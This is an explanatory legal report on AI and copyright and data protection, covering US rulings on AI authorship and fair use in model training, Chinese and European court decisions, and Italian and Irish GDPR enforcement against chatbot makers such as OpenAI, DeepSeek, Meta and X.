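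Allen and Keirsey both wrote prompts and chose among AI outputs. Keirsey received a registration because he chose small pieces and decided where each one went. Allen did not, because he chose whole images and declined to limit his claim to his edits. The distinction follows from the Office's reasoning, since viewers can see decisions about placement in the result. But it also means that a change of software can matter more than how much thought an artist puts in.

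### The argument from photography

The best argument against the Office comes from an 1884 case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde. A lithography company had copied a photograph by Napoleon Sarony and argued that photographs had no human author because a machine produced them. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, the Supreme Court ruled for Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

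Allen argues that his prompts did the same job and that the Office holds AI users to a standard it has never applied to photographers. A photographer who captures a bird by luck can still own the copyright in the picture. In an often quoted 1951 opinion, an appeals court suggested that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the resulting change as his own and copyright it.

The U.S. Copyright Office replied that the engraver's accident was still the engraver's own work, while Allen wants to adopt something that software made. The Office agrees that an author may use a machine. In Sarony's case, though, the Court listed specific decisions visible in the photograph, and Allen never said he had specified the number of figures, their clothes or where the light fell. Photographers don't hold copyright in everything in the frame either. One court held that a photographer had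 no copyright in the pose, the clothes or the church in the picture.

Both sides are partly right. Photography shows that unpredictability alone can't disqualify a work, as the Office says. The comparison also shows that the Office asks more of AI users on the registration form, since a landscape photographer doesn't have to disclaim the sky. But photographers, too, get copyright only in what they decided, and the examples in the file suggest that a user decides very little by writing a short prompt.

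The cases about hired artists are less helpful than the Office suggests, because they settled which of two people was the author. When the other party is a machine, ruling against the person who gave the directions leaves the work without an author, and those courts did not have to consider whether that would be a good result.

Most of the disagreement is about whether a long, specific prompt can ever determine enough of an image for the user to count as its author. The Office's evidence doesn't settle this. Its twelve different pitchers show that three words leave a lot open, but not how much several hundred words would leave open, or what happens when a user can correct the picture instead of starting again. The Office conceded part of this when it told the court that Allen's case does not concern the newer models, released from early 2025, that can edit an image step by step in response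 to plain English.

### What the courts have decided

Thaler sued the Office in June 2022. A federal district judge ruled against him in August 2023, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court agreed in March 2025. The appeals judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act as a whole. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and an application has to give the author's nationality or home country. The judges reasoned that these provisions make sense only if the author is human.

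Thaler's theory that the picture was a work made for hire also failed because the Act requires a human being to have authored the work "in the first instance". In court, he argued that he was the author himself, since he had built and used the machine, but the judges declined to consider this because he had told the Office the opposite. They did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, and they expressly left open how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool.

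On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. The denial sets no precedent and expresses no view on who was right. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* observed that the case covered only the extreme case of a picture with no claimed human contribution, which is rare in practice.

Allen's lawsuit, filed in Colorado in September 2024, raises the question of whether prompting an AI can make a person the author of the resulting image, which Thaler's did not. Both sides have asked Judge William Martínez to decide the case without a trial. He had not ruled as of late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). He does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's decision in Thaler's case, because Colorado is in a different circuit.

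Much depends on whether the judge treats the dispute as one of law or fact. After *Loper Bright*, he has to decide for himself what "authorship" means in the statute. The Office says this meaning is long settled and that it only applied the settled meaning to the facts of one application, which would entitle its decision to considerable deference. Allen says the Office invented a new legal standard from the Register's 1965 remarks.

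Even if Allen wins, he may get less than he wants. The Office argues that the judge could only send the application back for another look, not order the Office to register the picture. His case is also a poor test because he kept his final prompt secret, so nobody at the Office could compare it with the image it produced.

Ankit Sahni may have a stronger case. He had an AI program repaint his own photograph of a sunset over a building in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the image in December 2023, and he sued in California on 8 May 2026 (Copyright Alliance, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026*, 2026). IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) points out that it is hard to say what Sahni should have disclaimed, since the photograph was his and is still visible in the result. Under its own 2025 report, the Office should at least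 explain why none of the photograph counts toward authorship.

### The opposite answer in Beijing

A Chinese court gave copyright protection to a picture made by prompting an AI before any American court had considered one. The case, *Li v. Liu*, was decided in November 2023. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman and posted it on a social media site. Liu, a blogger, used it to illustrate a poem, without permission and with Li's watermark removed. Li sued in the Beijing Internet Court, which hears online disputes.

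The court held that the picture was a work and that Li was its author. It agreed with the American position that an AI model cannot be an author, and it did not think the model's developers had created this picture. But Li had chosen and ordered prompts for the woman's appearance and the composition, set the technical parameters, and changed the prompts and parameters after seeing the first results. The judges found that these choices expressed his own taste and judgment.

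The judges also used the comparison with cameras. They reasoned that smartphones have made photography much easier, but a photograph still counts as a work if the photographer made original choices. They ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

Chinese courts do not treat one another's judgments as binding precedent in the American sense, but other Chinese courts have since reached similar results. In 2025 a court in Changshu, near Shanghai, held that copyright protected a picture of a giant half-heart beside a river, which its creator had made with Midjourney and then edited in Photoshop. The copyright did not stop a company from building a real half-heart, because the company had copied only the idea.

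A court in Zhangjiagang reached the opposite conclusion that year in a case over pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair. The designer had used simple prompts and could neither produce the original records nor generate the same pictures again. The Beijing Internet Court has also ruled against a claimant who reconstructed the creative process afterwards instead of keeping a record of it.

The US and China are therefore closer than *Li v. Liu* alone suggests. Both require a human author and look at evidence of what the person did. Chinese courts accept carefully chosen prompts and settings as evidence of authorship, while the Copyright Office accepts them only when the person has also arranged, altered or supplied something. Allen would have had a fair chance in Beijing, but probably only if he had shown the court his prompts.

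### One rule is firmer than the other

The Copyright Office adopted its ban on AI authors and its position on prompts within about a year of each other, but the ban is better established. It has survived a full round of court challenges, and the new administration's lawyers continued to defend it after the change of government in January 2025. No new Register has had the chance to reconsider either policy, because Shira Perlmutter has remained in charge throughout, despite the administration's attempt to remove her.

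No court has approved the Copyright Office's position on prompts, which has lasted since 2023 mainly because applicants usually have little reason to sue. They can disclaim the AI-generated part in a sentence, whereas Allen has spent years on his case with the backing of Thaler's campaign, the Artificial Inventor Project.

Decision-makers abroad also agree about the ban on machine authors much more than about prompts. Chinese judges excluded machines for their own reasons. American judges had excluded a monkey, and the spirits who supposedly dictated a religious book, long before anyone asked about image generators. The American rule on machines therefore probably did not depend on Thaler's application coming first. On prompts, judges abroad with similar facts and the same analogy to cameras reached the opposite conclusion from the Office. This suggests that the Office had a choice in February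 2023, and that it turned its ruling on one applicant's comic book into a national standard within a month.

People have come to rely on that standard. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025 and a year later put the number in the thousands, with each claim limited to the human part. Lawyers and teachers repeat the rule to people who may never apply for registration. The law firm Reed Smith warns businesses in *Supreme Court denies certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* that instructions to an AI, however many, may not be enough for copyright. AUC Woodruff Library's slides for a university audience, *AI and Copyright in the US* (2026), present the Office's categories almost as if they were law.

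Most of this would be fairly easy to undo, though. If a court or a later Register decided that detailed prompts can make someone an author, people with limited certificates could apply to widen them. The change would mainly hurt people who had copied prompted images believing they were free to use. The Office also tied its conclusion to the technology of early 2025 and promised to keep watching its development. As image software gets better at following exact instructions, the pitchers in the file become weaker evidence, and the Office could change its answer on prompts without changing its definition of an author.

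## Courts and the use of copyrighted works to train AI

Image generators raise a second copyright question, about the pictures their makers copied to build them. To train a model, a company copies a huge amount of text, images or music onto its own computers. Software then runs the material through the model piece by piece and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or restoring a blurred picture.

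Copyright owners have the exclusive right to make copies. In the United States, a company that trains a model without their permission usually claims fair use, the rule that allows some unauthorised copying, such as quoting a book in a review. Judges developed this rule in the nineteenth century. When Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976, it told judges to weigh four factors and left the rest to them:

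1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask whether the copying is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
2. The nature of the copied work. A novel gets more protection than a factual summary.
3. How much of the work the user copied.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the fair use factors together, without a formula. AI companies rely heavily on a 2015 decision in which a federal appeals court in New York let Google scan millions of whole books for a search engine. Google's users saw only short extracts, which helped them find books but could not replace the books.

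### A legal search engine comes first

The first American ruling on fair use in AI training concerned a legal search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes how Ross, a start-up, used those headnotes to build a competitor to Westlaw.

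Ross had about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright, but it needed examples of good answers to legal questions. Its contractor, LegalEase Solutions, wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers based many questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's finished product returned only passages from opinions.

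Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut down its platform the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit. In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, left fair use to a jury. In February 2025 he reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters without a trial. He found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes because the memo questions were so close to the headnotes, and so unlike the court opinions, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

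Judge Bibas held that the use was not transformative because Ross wanted to build "a competing legal research tool" (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). In some older cases, courts had let programmers copy software temporarily to make their own products compatible with it. The judge found those cases different because the programmers had needed to copy and Ross had not (Skadden, *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, 2025). He also counted harm to a potential market for headnotes as training data, because Ross had not shown that no such market existed.

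The second and third factors favoured Ross, because headnotes involve little creativity and Ross did not show them to its users. Judge Bibas gave more weight to the other two. He also noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, which produces new text or images.

### Two judges in San Francisco disagree

Four months later, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI within two days of each other. In both cases, authors had sued a company for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on their books.

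In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was highly transformative and a fair use. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books. He also held that it was fair use for Anthropic to scan print books it had bought and then discard the paper copies. But the company had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, and he held that keeping these in a permanent central library was a separate use that was not fair.

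In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, which had trained its Llama models on books from similar pirate libraries. He treated the downloads as a step towards training, so their source mattered much less to him than to Judge Alsup. But he stressed that he was ruling only on the evidence the thirteen authors had presented, and he thought training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

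His reason was market dilution. A model trained on novels can produce large numbers of competing novels, which together may reduce human writers' sales even if none of them copies a sentence. The plaintiffs had barely argued this point and offered almost no evidence for it, while Meta had produced evidence that Llama had not hurt their sales.

Judge Alsup had rejected the same idea. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well because they may later write competing books. Judge Chhabria answered that no schoolchild can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the time a human author needs.

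The wording of the statute supports Judge Chhabria's theory, because the fourth fair use factor covers the effect on the market without limiting how it occurs. But copyright has normally protected authors from people who copy their expression, while competition from new works in the same genre has been lawful. The evidence his theory requires is also hard to collect, because an author has to show that readers bought AI-written books instead of human-written ones.

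| | *Ross* (Judge Bibas) | *Bartz* (Judge Alsup) | *Kadrey* (Judge Chhabria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the training serve a new purpose? | No, Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw | Yes | Yes |
| Do lost fees for training licences count as harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Does competition from AI-written works count? | Did not arise | No | Yes, with evidence |
| Does it matter if the copies were pirated? | Did not arise | Yes, keeping them was a separate infringement | Only a little |
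| Who won? | Thomson Reuters | Anthropic on training, the authors on piracy | Meta |

### The price of a pirated book

Judge Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. In July 2025 he let the authors sue on behalf of other owners whose books the company had downloaded. Only books registered with the Copyright Office in time qualified, so a voluntary registration system helped determine who got paid. About 482,000 works qualified. A jury would have had to award about $360 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, and could have awarded about $72 billion at the $150,000 maximum for deliberate copying.

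Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a work before lawyers' fees, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

A settlement like this is a contract and sets no precedent. The judge who approves it checks whether it treats the people it covers fairly, without deciding who would have won. The settlement also ended the case before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, could review Judge Alsup's view that training is fair use. But the amount is public, so a publisher's lawyer can ask for the same sum per book, and an AI company can budget for it. Mills reports that lawyers already cite the per-work figure as a benchmark in later lawsuits.

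The amount Anthropic agreed to pay per book in its settlement is a poor measure of what a book is worth as training data. Anthropic was paying to avoid a verdict on piracy, and it received no licence for future training. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, it could lawfully have bought a second-hand copy of each book and scanned it. In 2024, HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year training licence worth $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. The two sums are close enough that people may treat them as a going rate, although one is for past piracy and the other for future permission.

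Copyright owners have also taken up the distinction between training on a work and obtaining it. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 and alleged, according to Mills, that it had scraped their websites in breach of the sites' terms and bypassed technical protections. Owners who make that kind of claim could win even if a court finds the training itself fair. Owners continue to sue, and Harfield (2026) counted eight new AI copyright cases in the United States in November alone in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

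### The first appeals court ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld Judge Bibas's decision. It was the first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. In March, Ross had told the judges that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, citing Anthropic's filings against the Defense Department (Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026)). Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied creative material for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with the company it copied from.

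The ruling does not decide whether a chatbot company may train on novels. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross's AI was not generative, that headnotes are relatively uncreative, and that Ross competed more directly with the owner than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do. The first and third differences help the chatbot companies, but the second hurts them because copyright protects novels and songs more strongly than headnotes.

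The court's reasoning about licences may matter most for later cases. Mills quotes its finding that the market for licensing headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had already trained its own search product on the headnotes, and the judges did not think the lack of licences to other companies showed that no market existed. Judges Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost fees for training licences. Judge Chhabria called the argument circular because owners can charge for training only if unlicensed training is unlawful, which is the question the court has to answer.

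The circularity objection is sound, but it is weaker against Thomson Reuters than against most authors. Thomson Reuters was itself using the headnotes as training material, so their value for that purpose did not depend on a court forcing anyone to buy a licence. A novelist who has never trained a model would have to rely on other people's licensing deals to show that value.

Copyright owners and their critics read the decision differently. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents owners. The Authors Alliance, a non-profit that favours wide access to knowledge, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges had misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a sentence if its idea can be expressed in only a few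 ways. The objection is serious because a headnote often has to follow the court's language closely to be accurate. It matters less for generative AI, since few people would argue that a novel could have been written in only a few ways.

Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). It had earlier said it planned to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). Trial judges in the three states must follow the panel's ruling unless one of those courts sets it aside. Judges elsewhere are not bound by it, but many AI companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where copyright owners can generally sue them.

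### The Copyright Office's report and its director

The Copyright Office had less influence on this question than on AI-generated pictures, because nobody needs its approval to train a model. In May 2025 it released a pre-publication version of a report on training. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, depending on the works, their source, the purpose and the controls on the model's output. It wrote that commercial training on vast numbers of works to make material that competes with them "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially if the company obtained the works illegally.

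The Office accepted the market dilution theory six weeks before Judge Chhabria did, though it admitted that the theory was new to the courts. It also thought lost licence fees should count wherever a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, which is close to the position the Third Circuit took in 2026. The report does not bind judges, and since *Loper Bright* they have owed it only as much respect as its reasoning deserves. The Office recommended that the government let licensing develop without intervening.

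The White House tried to remove the Register, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out. It had dismissed the Librarian of Congress, who appoints the Register, the day before the report. Representative Joe Morelle, a Democrat, said that Perlmutter had lost her job for refusing to approve Elon Musk's plans to train AI on copyrighted works. The timing fits his account but doesn't prove it, since the Librarian's dismissal came before the report.

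Perlmutter sued, arguing that only a lawfully appointed Librarian could dismiss her. A trial judge refused to reinstate her while the case went on, but in September 2025 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to let her keep working during her appeal. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. In January 2026 the justices put off ruling on the request until they had decided two other cases about the president's power to dismiss officials, so she stayed in office.

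If the administration had replaced her, a new Register could have withdrawn the report as quickly as the USPTO dropped its *Pannu* guidance. Withdrawing it would not have changed the law on training, because the judges were already reaching their own conclusions.

### Where legislatures had already chosen

Japan and the European Union passed laws on this kind of copying before generative AI was widely known. Japan amended its Copyright Act in 2018 to let anyone use works for data analysis, and for other purposes that do not involve enjoying what the works express, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner. In 2024 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs issued guidance that narrowed the exception somewhat, taking the view that it does not cover a developer who trains a model in order to reproduce the creative expression of particular works.

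The EU's 2019 copyright directive includes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Research organisations may mine anything they can lawfully access. Everyone else may do so unless the owner has opted out, which for online material must be done in a machine-readable form. Lawyers still argue over whether the exception covers generative AI, since the legislators had other uses in mind. But the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, which makes little sense unless the exception covers at least some training.

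In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the copyright exception for text and data mining does not cover memorisation by an AI model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT returned almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that its weights therefore contained copies of them, even though nobody can open a file and read them. It accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing training data, but held that memorisation goes beyond analysing a text for information. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

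A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Li used in the Beijing case. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and British copyright does not cover copying abroad. It then argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that a model that does not store or reproduce any of the pictures is not a copy of them. She later allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

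The two judgments conflict less than they appear to. The Munich judges had evidence that ChatGPT could recite particular texts, while the evidence before the London judge was that the model held none of Getty's pictures. A model can memorise a famous song that appears many times in its training data and keep nothing recognisable of most other material. Both courts could be right about the facts before them, although the Munich judges would probably find copying in more models than the London judge would.

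In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised its article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. In April 2025 a court near Budapest asked the EU Court of Justice whether training involves copying, whether the 2019 exception covers it, and whether the company is responsible when a chatbot's answer matches part of a press article. A ruling from the Court of Justice binds judges in every member state, so this case has a wider reach than the Munich judgment. EU legislators can amend the directive if they disagree with the ruling.

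### What a reversal would cost

American judges agreed that only humans can be inventors, but judges in the same courthouse disagreed about training AI on copyrighted works, even though they applied the same four fair-use factors. The statute therefore leaves judges a real choice, and it may matter which cases reach the appeals courts first. The first to get there, *Ross*, involved a defunct company that had copied from a direct competitor, which is about as unfavourable as the facts could be for an AI developer. Appeals judges who hear a chatbot case will probably start by deciding how closely it resembles *Ross*.

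Licensing deals strengthen the effect of early rulings. In 2024, News Corp agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism in a deal that its own newspaper, the Wall Street Journal, valued at more than $250 million over five years. Some companies buy licences partly because they fear losing in court. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, each licence is also evidence of a market, which makes the next court more likely to rule against a company that has no licence. Pierson describes this kind of self-reinforcing process.

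Despite these deals, courts could change course and declare all training fair without causing very large losses. Most licences last a few years, and a buyer could decline to renew. Many also include access to archives or the right to show current articles, which a company would still want. Publishers who had counted on the income would lose the most.

A ruling that training is unlawful would be much more expensive than one that it is lawful, because the companies have already built their products on the assumption that it is lawful. Nobody knows a cheap and reliable way to remove one author's influence from a finished model, and retraining a large model without the disputed works costs a great deal. A judge who found the training unlawful would therefore have good reason to order payment and leave the model in use. Under its settlement over pirated books, Anthropic had to pay and destroy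 the files, but it kept the models.

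## Data protection authorities and chatbots

The text that companies copy to train chatbots contains facts about living people, taken from news articles, forum posts and personal websites. In the European Union, this text is therefore also subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has covered any information relating to an identifiable person. The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it. Each member state has a data protection authority that can investigate a company, order it to stop using people's data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

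### What the GDPR requires

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases for every use of personal data. Three matter most for chatbots: the person has consented, the company needs the data to fulfil a contract with that person, or it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests and rights do not override. Developers that train on scraped web text cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned in it for consent and have no contract with most of those people, so they usually claim a legitimate interest.

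The company must also tell people clearly what it does with their data, even if they have never used its product. It must keep the data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors, which is difficult for software that generates answers word by word and sometimes produces false details about real people. The company must consider the risks to children when it designs the service, and if the service relies on consent, a parent must give it for a younger child.

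Under the EU's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment leads cases about data use that affects several countries, and it works with the other authorities before deciding. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead authority. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that this concentrates power in one country and rewards companies for settling there. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can act against it separately.

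### Italy blocks two chatbots

Italy's authority, the Garante, moved first. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop using the data of people in Italy. In a later decision, the Garante listed its concerns: Luka had not said which legal basis covered which use of data, it had no age check, and it could not rely on a contract to use children's data. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

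The Garante next acted against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards belonging to some paying subscribers. The Garante learned of this from the press. On 30 March its president, acting alone under an emergency procedure, temporarily banned OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off Italian users. Besides the bug, the president objected that OpenAI had not told people it trained on their data, had no evident legal basis for doing so, produced false statements about real people, and did not check ages although its own terms excluded children under 13.

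The Garante's board held a video call with OpenAI's managers on 5 April. OpenAI later described what followed as a letter of commitments from the company and then a second order from the Garante, so the terms were partly negotiated. That order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), contained nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April for the ban to lift, and two later. The main ones were:

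| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data | Published a new notice and linked to it from the home, login and sign-up pages |
| Let non-users object to the use of their data for training | Opened an online form |
| Correct false statements about people, or erase the data if correction was impossible | Accepted requests by form or email, and said it was still researching how to correct errors |
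| Stop citing a contract as the basis for training on users' chats | Chose legitimate interest |
| Ask users' ages before letting them in | Asked new users for a date of birth, shut out under-13s, and had teenagers confirm that a parent agreed |
| Introduce real age checks by 30 September | Hired a company called Yoti to check ages in Italy by selfie, identity document or credit card |
| Run a media campaign agreed with the Garante | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without agreeing them first |

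ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April with changes, some of which also applied outside the country. The Garante said OpenAI had given extra information to European users and non-users, and in some cases to people outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reported that all European users could use the form to opt out of training.

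### A fine of €15 million

The Garante kept investigating after the service returned, and formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR in January 2024. Its final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), became public that December. The decision covered only the four months between ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and the ban, apart from a charge over the media campaign that OpenAI had to run by 15 May 2023.

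The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for three connected failings. OpenAI could not prove that it had chosen a legal basis before it started training. Its privacy policy, available only in English, did not tell non-users that it was training on their data, and it had no age checks. The Garante rated these failings as highly serious because ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy and the training data could include anyone in the country with information online.

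OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, had not expected it to become a major consumer service, and had started its legal paperwork in January 2023. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it uses people's data and cannot wait to see whether the product succeeds.

Another €5.68 million was for the media campaign OpenAI had run without agreement, and €320,000 was for failing to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach. OpenAI had reported the breach to the Irish authority instead, a day before it formally created its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI said it had assumed the Irish authority would pass the report on. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

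The Garante penalised OpenAI for being unable to show that it had picked a legal basis in time. News reports suggested a broader finding. The Star's *Italian regulator fines OpenAI 15 mln euros for personal data abuses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. The Garante did not rule that legitimate interest can never justify training on scraped data, and its own conditions of April 2023 had offered OpenAI that basis for training on users' chats. Even if the fine had survived, it would not have settled whether a company may train on the open web.

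### The Court of Rome sends the case to Ireland

OpenAI could have closed the matter by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. The order to run a new campaign had been suspended automatically when OpenAI filed its case.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's civil court, annulled the whole decision. Judge Damiana Colla accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was the wrong authority, and did not decide the other nine.

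The dispute was about timing. OpenAI had created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's establishment in the EU. That was three weeks after the Garante accused OpenAI and almost nine months before it imposed the fine. The Garante tried to split the case by keeping the infringements it considered finished before February 2024 and sending Ireland those it considered still under way, including ChatGPT's false statements about people.

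Both sides relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The EDPB had concluded that when a company sets up its main or only establishment in an EU country during an investigation, the case moves to that country's authority, unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante pointed to a paragraph stating that the opinion concerned "mainly" continuing infringements. Judge Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". In her view, the EDPB had singled out continuing infringements because a company is more likely to move during one.

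She also thought the Garante's distinction would be unworkable. To determine whether the authority could rule on an infringement, a court would first have to decide whether the infringement had ended, and several authorities could end up with parts of the same case. Other national authorities had already handed their ChatGPT files to Ireland. Because the question was new, she left each side to pay its own costs.

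Her argument from certainty is persuasive, since anyone can check the date of a decision, while lawyers can argue for years about whether a breach has ended. Its weak point is Ireland's power to take over. *Establish, Then Escape*, a critique of the judgment, objects that a lead authority's power comes from the establishment, which did not exist when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If Ireland cannot punish conduct from before the establishment existed, nobody can. The EDPB's opinion partly answers this, because under it the lead authority should continue the transferred case, which makes little sense if that authority cannot decide it. No court has tested this, and the critics suggest that the EU Court of Justice may have to.

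ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) argues that companies can manage risk through their choice of European base and how quickly they get it recognised. The law firm expects the Irish authority to take up the original accusations. The Garante received the ruling on 19 March 2026, before the judge's reasons were available, and had not yet decided whether to appeal. No appeal had been reported by June.

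The ruling did not affect the Garante's emergency powers. Judge Colla listed the exceptions that let a national authority act against a company whose lead authority is elsewhere. One allows urgent measures, lasting up to three months, to protect people's rights. OpenAI met the Garante's first seven conditions in under three weeks, so the Garante could probably still use an emergency order to get similar changes from a company based in Dublin.

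### DeepSeek and companies with no European base

In January 2025 the Garante restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek's use of Italians' data. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not negotiate its return. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the ban was still in force in March 2026 and describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market for failing to engage with the GDPR.

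DeepSeek has no EU establishment, so about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. According to *Establish, Then Escape*, the Court of Rome's reasoning could let DeepSeek defeat all of these cases by opening an office in a member state. If the office were recognised a month before one of the authorities imposed a fine, that fine would be invalid and all the other pending cases would fail.

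The Garante has continued to issue orders of this kind. In October 2025 it provisionally banned the company behind Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude pictures of real people, according to Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante also fined the maker of the companion chatbot service Character.AI €158,000.

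### Ireland negotiates with Meta and sues X

Ireland's authority has changed companies' plans without fining them. In June 2024, after intensive talks with the authority, Meta agreed to pause plans to train its language models on public posts and comments by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe.

The pause lasted almost a year. By the time Meta started training in May 2025, it had given users clearer notices and a better way to object. It had also added safeguards that strip identifying details from the training data and filter the model's output. According to a Cross-Border Data Forum article, the new plan bore little resemblance to the original. That may overstate the change, because Meta still trained on users' public posts without asking for their consent.

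The authority was tougher on X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train the Grok chatbot. In August 2024 the authority asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop this, the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed to suspend the processing permanently, and the case ended in September without a judgment on whether the training had been lawful.

### From one company's dispute to a European opinion

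Meta's plans raised questions on which the national authorities had no common position. On 4 September 2024 the Irish authority referred these questions to the EDPB, using a GDPR procedure that lets any national authority ask for an opinion on a matter of general application. The law firm Byrne Wallace's *EDPB opinion on AI models and data protection compliance* called the request the first of its kind. The EDPB answered on 17 December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). An opinion does not bind companies directly, but national authorities must take the utmost account of it.

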